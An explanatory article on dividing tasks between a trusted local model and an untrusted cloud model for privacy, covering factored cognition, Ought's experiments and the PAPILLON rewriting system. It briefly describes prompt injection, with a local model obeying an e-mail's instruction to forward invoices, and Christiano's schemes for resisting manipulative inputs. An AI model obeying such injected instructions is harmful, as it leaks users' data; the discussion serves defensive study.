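# Splitting a Task Between AI Models So That None Sees Both the Sensitive Data and the Full Goal

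## Why divide a task between models, and what has to be hidden

Dividing a task between AI models lets a user get help from a powerful model without showing it everything. The user, or a program acting for the user, gives different parts of the task to different models, so that no outside model has both the private data and the purpose of the work. There are usually two models. A *local model* runs on hardware that the user controls and reads the private material. A *cloud model*, larger and more capable, runs on an outside company's servers and receives only a rewritten or partial request. Researchers have built most of these systems since 2024, but the ideas come from older work in cryptography, network design and the handling of classified information.

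### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth force reaching unbounded speed in a finite time. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The night before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a similar breakdown in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Buckmaster says he and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. He also says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*.

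In its written account, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI denies that its researchers or AI agents saw any of the pair's work before its public release, or that anyone accessed specific user data to solve the problem. However, it could not rule out that its models had improved with the help of "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products, though it thought this unlikely.

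No evidence shows that OpenAI used the pair's work, as Popular AI (2026) also notes in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*. It adds that one of the mathematicians raising the concern says he does not know whether it happened. Comparing the proofs does not settle the question. The pair's Euler proof concerns a fluid acted on by an outside force, which OpenAI's does not include. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, but two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, originally developed that method, so the similarity could have an innocent explanation.

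Whether the drafts could have entered training depends on the kind of account. By default, OpenAI does not train on what enterprise customers type, and users of personal accounts can opt out (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). Live Science could not establish whether an enterprise agreement covered Buckmaster's use. TNW listed the facts that would answer the question: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain.

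De-identifying an unpublished draft removes the names but leaves the idea. In a mathematician's draft, the idea is the valuable part, because it shows which problem to attack and how. The line of research can therefore be a secret even when every name and number in the draft is harmless. Even a very small leak may be enough to give it away. OpenAI says it began its effort on 1 September because of rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour it later traced to Buckmaster and Alpöge contained no mathematics and had the wrong equation, but it still helped to set off an effort in which the successful group alone ran about 10,000 agents at once.

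A user in this position could rely on the provider's terms, but can't check from outside that the provider keeps them. Commercial providers may train on conversations or suffer a breach of their servers. The user could instead run everything on a local model, but *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that local models often give worse answers than the best commercial ones. Dividing the task is an attempt to get most of the stronger model's help while keeping the private text local, so that nobody can train on it, steal it or subpoena it from the provider.

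### Identity, sensitive values and task intent

"Private" can mean several things here, and a method that protects one may do nothing for another. Take a request from an imaginary baker:

"I'm Marta Lindner of Lindner's Bakery in Kassel. We owe our flour supplier €41,200 and have cash for five weeks. Write asking to pay over six months."

Her *identity* is what links this request to her. Her name reveals it, and so do her login account and her computer's network address, which are not in the text. The *sensitive values* are specific details such as names, places, sums and dates. The *task intent* is her goal, which is to put off a debt because her business is running out of money. The table shows what a cloud model would receive if she hid only one of the three.

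| What she hides | What the cloud model receives | What still shows |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "I run a bakery in Kassel. We owe our flour supplier €41,200 and have cash for five weeks. Write asking to pay over six months," through a service that conceals her account and network address | A Kassel bakery's debt to the euro, which the supplier would recognise at once |
| Sensitive values | "I'm [NAME] of [BUSINESS] in [PLACE]. We owe [SUPPLIER] [AMOUNT] and have cash for [PERIOD]. Write asking to pay over [PERIOD]," from her own account | The holder of this account is short of cash and wants to delay a payment |
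| Task intent | "Write a courteous letter from a sports club asking the town to take back borrowed equipment in stages" | Somebody wants more time for something |

In the last case the local model would have to turn the sports club's letter back into a baker's letter, which is extra work and another chance to make a mistake.

Most privacy tools protect sensitive values, usually by *sanitisation*, which means removing, replacing or generalising sensitive content before sending the text. This can still reveal the goal of the task. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a regional health authority that wants help sharing out scarce medical supplies among hospitals. Its local model removes the hospitals' names, stocks, demands and priority weights. The remaining text is still a request to allocate limited medical supplies across hospitals so as to minimise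 the harm from shortages, and a reader could guess from that alone that an emergency may be under way.

Wang and colleagues divide task intent into two components. The *context* is the real-world setting, here a health authority with too few supplies. The *operation* is the computation or decision that the user wants, here an allocation that favours some hospitals over others. A user may need to hide only one of these. For example, if the public already knows about the emergency, the authority may still want to hide how it ranks the hospitals. The components are hard to separate in practice, because mentioning hospitals, demands and limited stocks suggests an allocation problem even if nobody asks for one. Marta's disguised letter, by contrast, changes the context completely but still contains a plea for more time.

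### Whom the user trusts, and for what

Work on this subject nearly always starts from the same pair of models, which Li and colleagues describe as "a trusted but weaker model" and "an untrusted but stronger one". Trusted here means only that the user is willing to let the model read private data, not that the model is competent. A model small enough to run on a laptop is easy to trust with a diary, but its size also makes it more likely to misjudge which lines to withhold from the stronger model.

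Published designs tend to assume that the local device can be trusted. Wang and colleagues assume that everything on it, including storage, rewriting and review, behaves as intended, and they leave compromised devices out of scope. *AVEC* (2025), a design in which a local model delegates queries to a remote one, likewise excludes malware on the user's machine. This is a reasonable way to isolate one problem, but it means that a good privacy result for such a system holds only while the local side works as intended.

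The standard assumption is that the cloud provider is *honest-but-curious*, meaning it follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn whatever it can from what it sees. In Wang and colleagues' version, the provider may store every message and analyse them together. They define privacy over the *transcript*, which is everything the cloud model sees and returns during the whole exchange, because a follow-up question can reveal what a careful first request hid.

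*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) gives a commercial reason to assume that a provider is honest: its business depends on its customers' trust, and any tampering they detected would destroy that trust. The argument is much weaker for reading stored messages, because customers would see no trace of it, whereas tampering might show up in the answers. It therefore makes sense to assume that the provider is honest but still guard against its curiosity. That curiosity need not involve bad intentions. A company whose terms let it train on personal accounts would count as curious even if nobody there wanted to spy on anyone, and a thief who copied its logs could make the same inferences as the company.

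The assumption leaves out attempts to mislead a model, which are a separate problem from keeping secrets from it. *AVEC* explicitly separates the two by treating the remote model as untrusted for privacy but trusted to return correct outputs. Either protection can fail without the other. A cloud model might answer every question correctly while its operator stores everything it receives. A local model might send nothing to any cloud model but still obey an instruction in a stranger's e-mail to forward the latest invoices. Security researchers call this second failure *prompt injection*, in which a model mistakes text in a document or web page for instructions.

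Keeping data secret requires limiting what goes out, while preventing manipulation requires limiting what incoming text can cause. Dividing a task only for secrecy may even make manipulation easier, because the local model requests help with work it cannot do itself and is therefore poorly placed to detect a wrong answer.

### Older ideas about dividing a secret

Military and intelligence organisations have long shared information on a *need-to-know* basis, under which people receive a piece of information only if their job requires it. Computer security has a similar principle called least privilege. *Partitioning as an Architecture for Privacy*, an Internet Architecture Board document by Kühlewind, Pauly and Wood, applies it to network protocols to separate who someone is from what they do. One of its examples is Oblivious HTTP, a protocol that sends a message through two parties. A relay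 sees the sender's network address but cannot read the message, and a gateway reads the message but never sees the address. This hides the sender's identity, but the gateway still gets the full text, so it would still see Marta's debt and her purpose.

*Need to Know* (2026) applies the principle to AI delegation, with the rule that the local model should disclose a detail if and only if the cloud model needs it to give effective help. This is better than deleting everything that looks like personal data. The local model should withhold Marta's exact debt, because it can fill in the sum afterwards, but it should probably disclose that she is writing to a supplier, because that affects the tone and content of the letter. However, what the user wants done is usually what the cloud model most needs to know, so the rule protects sensitive values far better than it protects task intent.

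*Split knowledge* goes further and divides the secret itself. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, has one definition for data in general and a stricter one for cryptographic keys. For data, it is enough that separate people or teams control the parts, so that no one knows the whole. For keys, each component must give no knowledge of the original key. If a firm cuts the six-digit code 482913 in half and gives 482 to one employee and 913 to another, neither knows the whole code, which satisfies the definition for data. But the split would fail the definition for keys, because each employee now has only 1,000 possibilities to try instead of a million.

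*Secret sharing* meets the stricter standard. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) showed how to divide data into *n* pieces, called shares, so that any *k* of them rebuild it, while *k* − 1 reveal "absolutely no information" about it. The simplest case has two shares and needs both. For example, the secret might be 42, from the range 0 to 99, and the first share 77, drawn at random from the same range. The second share is then 42 − 77 + 100 = 65, where adding 100 brings the result back into the range. Adding the two shares and subtracting 100 recovers the secret, since 77 + 65 − 100 = 42.

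Now suppose that a thief gets hold of the 65 alone. If the secret were 10, the other share would have to be 45. If the secret were 99, it would have to be 34. Each of the hundred possible secrets fits exactly one value of the missing share, and all hundred values were equally likely, so the thief knows precisely as much about the secret as before. Shamir's general method also covers cases such as "any two of three". It treats the secret as the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and gives each holder a different point on the line. Two points determine the line, and a single point is compatible with every crossing. (The arithmetic again wraps round, this time at a prime number.)

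A share is safe because, on its own, it is random noise. Cryptographers can compute on shares directly, but commercial chat models work on readable text, so they can't give useful answers about a share. A *sub-query*, one of the smaller questions into which a user or program has broken a request, must make sense to the model that answers it, so it carries some information. Splitting an ordinary request is therefore more like cutting the six-digit code in half than like using Shamir's method, and no theorem limits what the holder of one part can guess.

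Parts that are harmless separately may also be revealing together, which is called the *aggregation problem*. For example, in a city of 200,000 people where one in 400 is a baker, one in 80 is aged 54 and one in 10 is left-handed, each fact alone leaves at least 500 candidates. If the facts are independent, the expected number of people who match all three is 200,000 ÷ (400 × 80 × 10), or about 0.6, so a left-handed baker aged 54 is quite likely the only one.

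Separate requests can also reveal a purpose. On Monday Marta asks how much notice an employer must give to long-serving staff, on Wednesday how to end a commercial lease early, and on Friday what a second-hand bread oven is worth. None of these questions is secret, but anyone who sees all three can guess that a bakery is about to close.

Sending the questions to separate providers helps only if the providers do not share what they receive. Kühlewind and colleagues state that no technical measure in a protocol can currently guarantee this, and that even parties who never deal with each other may pass their information to a third who combines it. Each extra provider is also another organisation to trust. It is also hard to tell beforehand which facts to keep apart. Kühlewind and colleagues call this an open problem, and point to supposedly anonymous data that was later traced to individuals.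 A user who sends all the pieces to one provider from one account has even less protection, because the provider can read them in order.

Any system that divides a task between models raises two questions. The first is what the cloud model, or anyone who holds the whole transcript, can still infer about the user's identity, sensitive values and intent. Studies measure this *leakage* in different ways. Li and colleagues count how many private details from the original request appear in the outgoing one, while Wang and colleagues test whether a model can infer the intent. A system could do well on one measure and badly on the other. The second question is whether the division protects the secret or only leaves its protection to the weakest model, since the local model reads everything and in many designs also decides what to send.

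## Factored cognition: can hard work be done by workers who each see a small part?

Splitting a task for secrecy works only if each worker can do their part well without seeing the rest, and if somebody can then combine the parts. AI safety researchers were testing this by 2018, with people as the workers, under the name *factored cognition*. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, the research non-profit that ran most of the experiments, describes the aim as solving difficult problems with "small and mostly context-free contributions" from workers who do not know the larger task.

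Factored cognition starts from a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, which is too little time to learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. But the person can hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes by its own clock, but works so fast that its answer arrives at once. If every copy can call on 100 more, the second layer alone has 10,000 workers. Nobody knew whether such a tree of workers could solve every problem given enough layers.

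### A school trip as a tree of questions

Suppose a school wants to know whether 212 pupils and 18 teachers can travel to a museum by coach for less than €2,500. A coach has 52 passenger seats and costs €480 for the day. Four workers could divide the question like this:

| Worker | What the worker receives | Whom the worker asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The school's whole question, with all the numbers | B, then D | Yes, with €100 to spare |
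| B | "How many 52-seat coaches do 230 people need?" | C | 5 |
| C | "What is 230 divided by 52?" | Nobody | About 4.42 |
| D | "What do 5 coaches cost at €480 each?" | Nobody | €2,400 |

C can do the division without knowing that anyone is travelling, but B needs to know that the question is about coaches to round 4.42 up to five. If A had gone straight to C and rounded to the nearest whole number, the school would have booked four coaches and left 22 people behind. A also chose the questions and combined the answers. If A never asks whether a pupil uses a wheelchair, no worker further down can notice the omission.

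The tree hides the trip from C only as a side effect. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher whose proposals Ought set out to test, wanted to use such trees to build AI systems that are more capable than people but that people can still trust. In his scheme, a person answers hard questions with the help of a tree of assistants, and a model learns to imitate the whole tree's answers. Copies of that model then serve as the assistants in a larger tree, and the process repeats. Because every step is small and written down, a person can check any of them.

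Ought's tutorial for programmers, also titled *Factored Cognition*, contrasts such "process-based" systems, in which people supervise the reasoning steps, with systems trained only on whether the final result is good. This kind of supervision conflicts with privacy, because an inspector has to be able to read the whole tree, while a user with a secret wants to keep outsiders from reconstructing it.

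### Messages too short to carry an attack

Christiano saw a second use for giving each worker a narrow view, one closer to prompt injection. He worried about inputs that make a worker stop cooperating, such as a threat, a trick or an argument that persuades when it shouldn't. Adding copies of the same worker doesn't help if they all read the same text, because they will all fall for the same argument. In 2016 he proposed *security amplification*, combining workers into a group that is harder to attack than any member. The group would break up an incoming message so that nobody reads all of it. One worker might receive only a reference to "the sentence with this list of words", and ask others, who have each seen a single word, what the words mean.

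His argument depends on defining the complexity of a question *Q* as −log µ(*Q*), where µ(*Q*) is the probability that some random process generates *Q*. Less likely questions are therefore more complex. The group can divide any attack into harmless pieces if the simplest successful attack is more complex than the simplest pieces into which workers can divide their questions, and if each division produces pieces strictly simpler than the question they came from.

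A sub-question is simpler than its parent when many different parents could have led to it. "When did this happen?" might come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or from one about the effects of the Spanish flu. Christiano assumed that half the time the random process picks a question and then picks one of its *N* sub-questions. A sub-question is then simpler than its parent if that parent accounts for at most 1/(2*N*) of the total probability of the sub-question's possible parents. With 16 sub-questions the limit is 1/32, so each sub-question must leave out about five bits of information about which parent it came from.

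This is also a privacy condition, because someone who reads only the sub-question should have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original. Christiano was not writing about privacy, and he expected a better definition of complexity to replace this one. But his calculation shows why the same kind of splitting might protect privacy as well as guard against manipulation, and later systems use sub-queries to hide what a user wants.

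*Low-bandwidth oversight* applies the idea most strictly. Each worker accepts only inputs from a fixed set, small enough for people to search for attacks in advance. Christiano felt fairly safe with 10⁸ possible inputs and quite unsafe with 10³⁰. The smaller set allows any two words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or roughly ten words of ordinary English, which is more predictable. The larger set allows about 38 words of ordinary English. He estimated that ten people, each trying a new input every 30 seconds, could test about two million a year, and that a deliberate search would find attacks at least ten times as often as random sampling.

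Workers who each see only a small part of a task can do less. A translator who never sees a whole sentence translates it badly, and Christiano expected that after enough rounds of splitting, the remaining worker would know no French and could only suggest a dictionary. In principle, a list of responses to every permitted input could replace such a worker, so low-bandwidth oversight can handle only tasks that a vast arrangement of such lists could do. Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that this way of splitting could not work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

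Even when the work is split, an attacker's bad argument might stay convincing after workers have reduced it to an abstract outline and examined each step, and the group would then accept it just as one person would. The length limit is a bigger problem for everyday use, because a model that can read only ten words at a time is little help with a contract. More recent defences against prompt injection therefore let one model read the full document and keep that model separate from the one that plans.

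### Ought's trials with people

The first trials mostly measured how much slower divided work is. By the end of 2018, Ought (2018) had run seven one-hour sessions on Mosaic, a web application that gives each participant one question from a tree of questions. Each session had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In nearly all sessions, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college entrance test, usually with 90 seconds for each sub-question.

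Groups took at least one to two hours to answer a question that takes one person five to ten minutes, and they finished only a few of the questions they attempted in the hour they had. Time pressure caused some of the difficulty, so Ought planned to limit the text going in and out of each worker, to perhaps 400 characters, instead of limiting time. It concluded that dividing such work seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

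In a second set of trials, in autumn 2018, people worked on problems in relay. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that 103 programmers started on 40 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Each player had ten minutes with the notes and code so far, then handed both to someone who had not seen the earlier work. One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay players solved four problems in a total of 48 hours of work.

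A participant who commented on the article remembered opening ten-page documents that took the whole ten minutes to read. Players made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which they could do without understanding the full problem. The longest chain had 41 players and still failed, probably in part because nobody had time to find one wrong line of code.

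These numbers are weak evidence against factored cognition. The players were new to the method, and only 25 of the 40 problems had a chain of more than five people. Some players could not have solved the problems alone either, and Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison with solo work. Relay players could read the original problem but struggled because they had too little time to absorb the context, whereas a cloud model in a private system never receives that context.

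*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) came closer to that situation in an experiment with film reviews. An expert read a whole review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. A claim was accepted only if every step passed.

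Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments, the group accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. However, the researchers chose the pass marks after seeing the data, and choosing them in the same way brought accuracy to 55% even for claims without arguments. With another reasonable pass mark, accuracy on the full arguments fell to 59%.

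The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists, and the expert supported it with the reviewer's words "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the characters were immature adults, but the evidence was too scattered to fit easily into a short quotation. Another review praised a film through a long description, and no single sentence revealed much about the film's quality. The experts, who had read the whole reviews, made mistakes too. With the second pass mark, the judges wrongly rejected 12 true claims, and in eight of those cases the expert had built the argument badly.

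### Language models as the workers

Once language models could answer the questions, researchers could run such tests on thousands of them. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. One of their example questions is whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. In *factored decomposition*, the model writes two sub-questions and answers each in a separate context that contains neither the original question nor the other sub-question. The model is then given the original question again with the two answers, 1996 and 2004, and chooses "yes".

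They compared this with two methods that keep everything in one context. In *chain of thought*, the model reasons step by step before answering. In the other, it writes and answers sub-questions in one continuous text. Besides accuracy, they measured *faithfulness*, meaning how well the written reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer. In one test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning, because a model that relies on its reasoning should then often change its answer. In another, they had the user suggest a wrong answer and measured how far accuracy fell.

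| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Putting the sub-questions into separate contexts lowered accuracy by 3.8 points compared with answering them together. Accuracy was still above the 79.7% the model reached with worked examples but no written reasoning. The wrong suggestion did less harm because it did not reach the contexts that answered the sub-questions. It could still influence how the model combined the answers, which may explain part of the harm that remained. Sometimes the model wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and asked it again.

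That model is long out of date, and later work has taken splitting much further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong would be expected to fail after about a hundred. Their system gave each call to a model just one move to make, and repeated the call until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability *p*, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

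*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

For example, with *p* = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 moves, so the solution would probably still contain an error. A lead of four votes reduces this to about once in 96 million, which gives the whole solution a nearly 99% chance of being correct if errors are independent. The real system finished without a mistake, and relatively small models were enough. But Meyerson and colleagues assumed the steps were already defined, and left open how a system could find good ones itself. Unlike a request for business advice, Towers of Hanoi has a known method of solution.

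In other recent systems, the model decides how to divide the work. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that stores a long text outside the model and gives the model little more than the text's length and opening words. The model writes programs that split the text and send the pieces to other model calls. The questions in one test required comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a text of about 32,000 tokens, or word fragments. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the text directly, even though the text fitted easily within its input limit. It scored 58.0 when it could send pieces to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and 76.0 when those calls could make further model calls.

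Much of that gain came from writing programs, since GPT-5 reached 43.9 without helpers. On questions about large collections of code, helpers lowered the open model Qwen3-Coder's score from 66.0 to 56.0. In the GPT-5 runs, Zhang and colleagues put the stronger model at the top of the tree and the weaker one below. A user who wants to hide the goal has to do the reverse, because the worker at the top knows what the task is for.

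Splitting a task is not always worthwhile when secrecy is no concern. In *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), a method that plans sub-tasks and then carries them out scored 92.3% on school-level mathematics problems, compared with 93.2% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and used six times as many tokens. The instructions for carrying out each sub-task included the user's original question, so the workers knew the goal. Results from systems like this are therefore of little use for designing a private system.

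*Reasoning Shift: How Context Silently Shortens LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared how models handle a hard mathematics or science problem alone and alongside an unrelated one. If irrelevant material makes a model reason less, keeping it out of a sub-query could improve the answer as well as protect the user. However, the added material in this experiment was deliberately irrelevant, while the details a user withholds for privacy often matter to the answer. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tested models on two-step questions. In up to 18% of cases, a model answered both steps correctly but still got the whole question wrong, so correct sub-answers do not guarantee a correct final answer.

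### Tasks that need the whole view

The main objection to factored cognition is that some work needs one mind that holds all of it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated these proposals with Christiano, gave translation as an example. Someone who has learned French from thousands of sentences can translate a new one without being able to explain how, so there are no smaller steps to hand out. Similarly, a student who solves a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook draws on weeks of earlier exercises, which a worker with only 15 minutes has not done.

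Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, made a more general complaint in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Christiano could answer each objection separately, but Yudkowsky thought each answer made some other difficulty worse, and he saw no concrete version of the scheme in which everything worked at once. For example, limiting workers to short messages keeps out attacks but makes the workers less able, and allowing longer messages to restore that ability lets the attacks back in.

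Defenders reply first that a tree of workers can, in principle, run any computer program. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, demonstrated this by building a small general-purpose programming language out of questions and answers. So if a tree fails at some task, it is because its workers did not find the right program. The workers can use the tree to look for one by making "How should we approach this?" the first sub-question.

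Even recognizing what a picture shows may be divisible into small steps. Christiano tried a game in which two players argue over what an image shows. One says that it is a cat because the ears are pointed, then defends the pointed ears by the angle between two lines, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may inspect. After three rounds he believed that an honest player could win quite easily. The pairs test by Zhang and colleagues is firmer evidence of the same kind. A program that went through the pairs compared every entry with every other far better than a model that read the whole text at once, although the task seems to require having the whole text in mind.

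The theoretical replies allow for an enormous number of steps. Christiano and Ought could accept this because they planned to train a model to imitate the tree, without ever running all of it. A private user has to run the steps, and must wait and pay for every cloud call.

However, a private user needs much less than full factored cognition, because only the cloud model has to work without the context. The local model can read everything. The approach depends on whether the difficult part of the task can be separated from the sensitive part. For the school trip this is easy, because the arithmetic reveals almost nothing. For an unpublished proof like Buckmaster and Alpöge's it may be impossible, because the idea they would want to hide is also what they need help with. OpenAI's success with many agents is not a counterexample, because OpenAI had no reason to hide the goal from them.

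Even when the two parts separate, the local model has to do A's job in the school-trip tree, which is to choose the sub-questions, word them so that each makes sense alone, and combine the answers correctly. Ought's experts, who had read the whole review, often built poor arguments from it, and Claude sometimes wrote sub-questions that nobody could answer. A private system gives this work to its weakest model. If that model leaves out the question about the wheelchair, a stronger cloud model cannot correct the omission, because the cloud model has not been told that there is a trip.

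## PAPILLON: a local model that rewrites private requests

The local model has to do less in PAPILLON than with a tree of questions, because it sends the cloud model only one request and works with one answer. It first rewrites the request to include less private content while still asking for the needed help, a method known as *privacy rewriting*. Li and colleagues, who built PAPILLON, call this use of two models *privacy-conscious delegation*.

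### One job application in three steps

One of their test requests came from someone who had applied for a job as a processor in operations at WIPRO, an Indian technology company, in the city of Noida. The person wanted a formal email to the human resources department, saying that they had the right skills, had attached a résumé and hoped for consideration. PAPILLON handled the request like this:

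1. The local model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote a new prompt. It asked for a general template for an email following up on an application for a processor job in operations, with a polite expression of interest and a mention of attached documents. The employer and the city were gone.
2. The cloud model, GPT-4o-mini, received only this prompt. It returned a template with blanks for the company's name, the date of the application and the applicant's experience.
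3. The local model read the template together with the original request and wrote the final email, which named WIPRO and Noida again.

The final email was usable, but the task had shifted slightly. The user wanted the company to consider the application, but the email asked how it was progressing and left a blank for the number of days since the user had applied. This shift began with the local model's prompt, which asked for a follow-up email. The final email also praised WIPRO's "commitment to innovation and excellence", which the user had not mentioned.

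In other cases the shift ruined the answer. One user asked for a rewording of a message that recommended an Uber as the cheapest and quickest way to collect some equipment. The local model turned this into a general question about shipping delicate electronics, which contained no private items. GPT-4o-mini replied with advice about carriers and packaging. The local model still had the original message, but its final version recommended FedEx or UPS instead of the Uber, so the user would have sent a colleague the wrong recommendation.

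The local model follows written instructions in both steps. Without retraining the model, Li and colleagues improved these instructions with a program that proposes new wordings and keeps the ones that score best. Wordings scored higher for good final answers and properly formed prompts, and lost points for leakage.

### The PUPA benchmark and its two scores

To test PAPILLON, Li and colleagues assembled PUPA, a set of 901 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT or GPT-4. They come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations gathered with users' consent. The requests concern job and visa applications, financial and corporate matters, and quoted emails and messages. Li and colleagues used 300 to tune the instructions and a separate 237 for the test.

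GPT-4o-mini marked the private items by redacting each request. Its instructions were to remove personally identifiable information such as names, company names, places, addresses and social media links. Whatever it removed became the list of private items, about three per request on average. *Leakage* is the share of those items that another model still finds in the rewritten prompt:

leakage = private items still present ÷ private items in the original request.

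For example, one PUPA request is a message telling a man called Frank that Vincent has agreed to 1.75 instead of 2.00, and that Amsterdam knows about it. Its three private items are the two men's names and "Amsterdam". Here are three ways in which a local model might rewrite it:

| Possible rewritten prompt | Private items present | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| "Reply to Frank: Vincent accepts 1.75 instead of 2.00, and Amsterdam knows." | 3 of 3 | 100% |
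| "Reply to a colleague: the other side accepts 1.75 instead of 2.00, and Amsterdam knows." | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| "Reply to a colleague: the other side accepts 1.75 instead of 2.00, and head office knows." | 0 of 3 | 0% |

The last prompt gets a perfect score of zero because prices were not on the list of private items, but it still contains the price, which a competitor would probably want more than the names. PAPILLON's actual rewrite left the price out by asking GPT-4o-mini to describe an imaginary negotiation. The final message then discussed the two companies that GPT-4o-mini had invented.

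A system's leakage figure is the average over all requests. An average of 7.5% over 237 requests could mean that about 18 requests leaked everything and the rest leaked nothing, or that many requests each leaked one item out of several. These two cases would pose very different risks to an individual user.

The second score, *quality*, compares PAPILLON's final answer with the answer the user originally got from ChatGPT or GPT-4. Models that judge pairs of answers tend to favour one position, so Li and colleagues asked the judge twice, swapping the order, whether the first answer was at least as good as the second.

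| Is PAPILLON's answer at least as good? | Is the original answer at least as good? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Quality kept |
| Yes | Yes | Tie, so quality kept |
| No | No | Contradiction, treated as a tie, so quality kept |
| No | Yes | Quality lost |

This is a lenient test, because three of the four combinations count as success. A judge that chose at random each time would find quality kept for 75% of requests. The real judge was more discriminating, since the weakest version of PAPILLON scored only 41.2%.

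Li and colleagues also compared the judge with people on 50 pairs of answers, and people disagreed with it on about a third of them. They agreed on 17 of the 24 pairs (70.8%) where the judge rated the local model's answer worse, and on 17 of the 26 (65.4%) where it rated that answer at least as good. Agreement was higher for the leakage score, which most participants agreed with for 86% of the 50 prompts they checked. Where they disagreed, the judge had usually reported a leak that was not there.

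### What the cloud model added

In the final version, published in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, Li and colleagues report that PAPILLON kept quality for 85.5% of requests with 7.5% leakage. Both models date from mid-2024 and are far behind the best now available, so the comparisons are more useful than the headline figures.

| System | Quality kept | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
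| GPT-4o-mini with the full request | 88.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini with the redacted request | 77.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone with the full request | 81.5% | Nothing sent |
| PAPILLON with its first instructions | 71.8% | 17.4% |
| PAPILLON with improved instructions | 85.5% | 7.5% |

PAPILLON beat simple redaction by 8.3 points. Some of that lead may come from its last step, in which the local model puts the names back. The redaction score was based on GPT-4o-mini's answers to the redacted requests, without that step, so using a local model to fill in the blanks might have narrowed the gap.

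PAPILLON did only slightly better than the local model alone. Llama-3.1-8B kept quality for 81.5% of requests without sending anything out, so PAPILLON's advantage was four points, or nine or ten requests out of 237. With its first instructions, PAPILLON did worse than the local model. The choice of cloud model also made little difference within PAPILLON. GPT-4-turbo scored 91.0% and the older GPT-3.5-turbo 64.3% on full requests, but they scored 87.4% and 83.8% inside PAPILLON. Response quality evidently depended mostly on the local model, which is unsurprising when so many of the requests are for ordinary emails. Such requests are a poor test of whether a user can get a strong model's help with something difficult.

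The choice of local model mattered much more. With the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, PAPILLON kept quality for only 58.0% of requests and leaked 39.3% of private items, even after Li and colleagues improved its instructions. Mistral-Small, a larger model, nearly matched the best quality at 85.3% but leaked 27.4%. It protected people's names better than nationalities or company names, and protected private details less well when they were in text the user wanted translated.

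### Facts and purposes that the score leaves out

Li and colleagues chose kinds of request in which people state names and companies outright, because these are easy to find and count. They acknowledge that medical conditions and sexual preferences are private too, but harder to extract. The score also doesn't count facts that a reader can infer, so replacing "Noida" with "a city near Delhi" would probably count as removing it.

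The score also doesn't measure whether a prompt reveals the purpose of a request. The rewritten job prompt had a leakage score of zero, but OpenAI, which runs GPT-4o-mini, could still see from it that the user had applied for a processor job and was waiting for news. Someone hiding a job search from their employer would care more about revealing that than about revealing the word "Noida".

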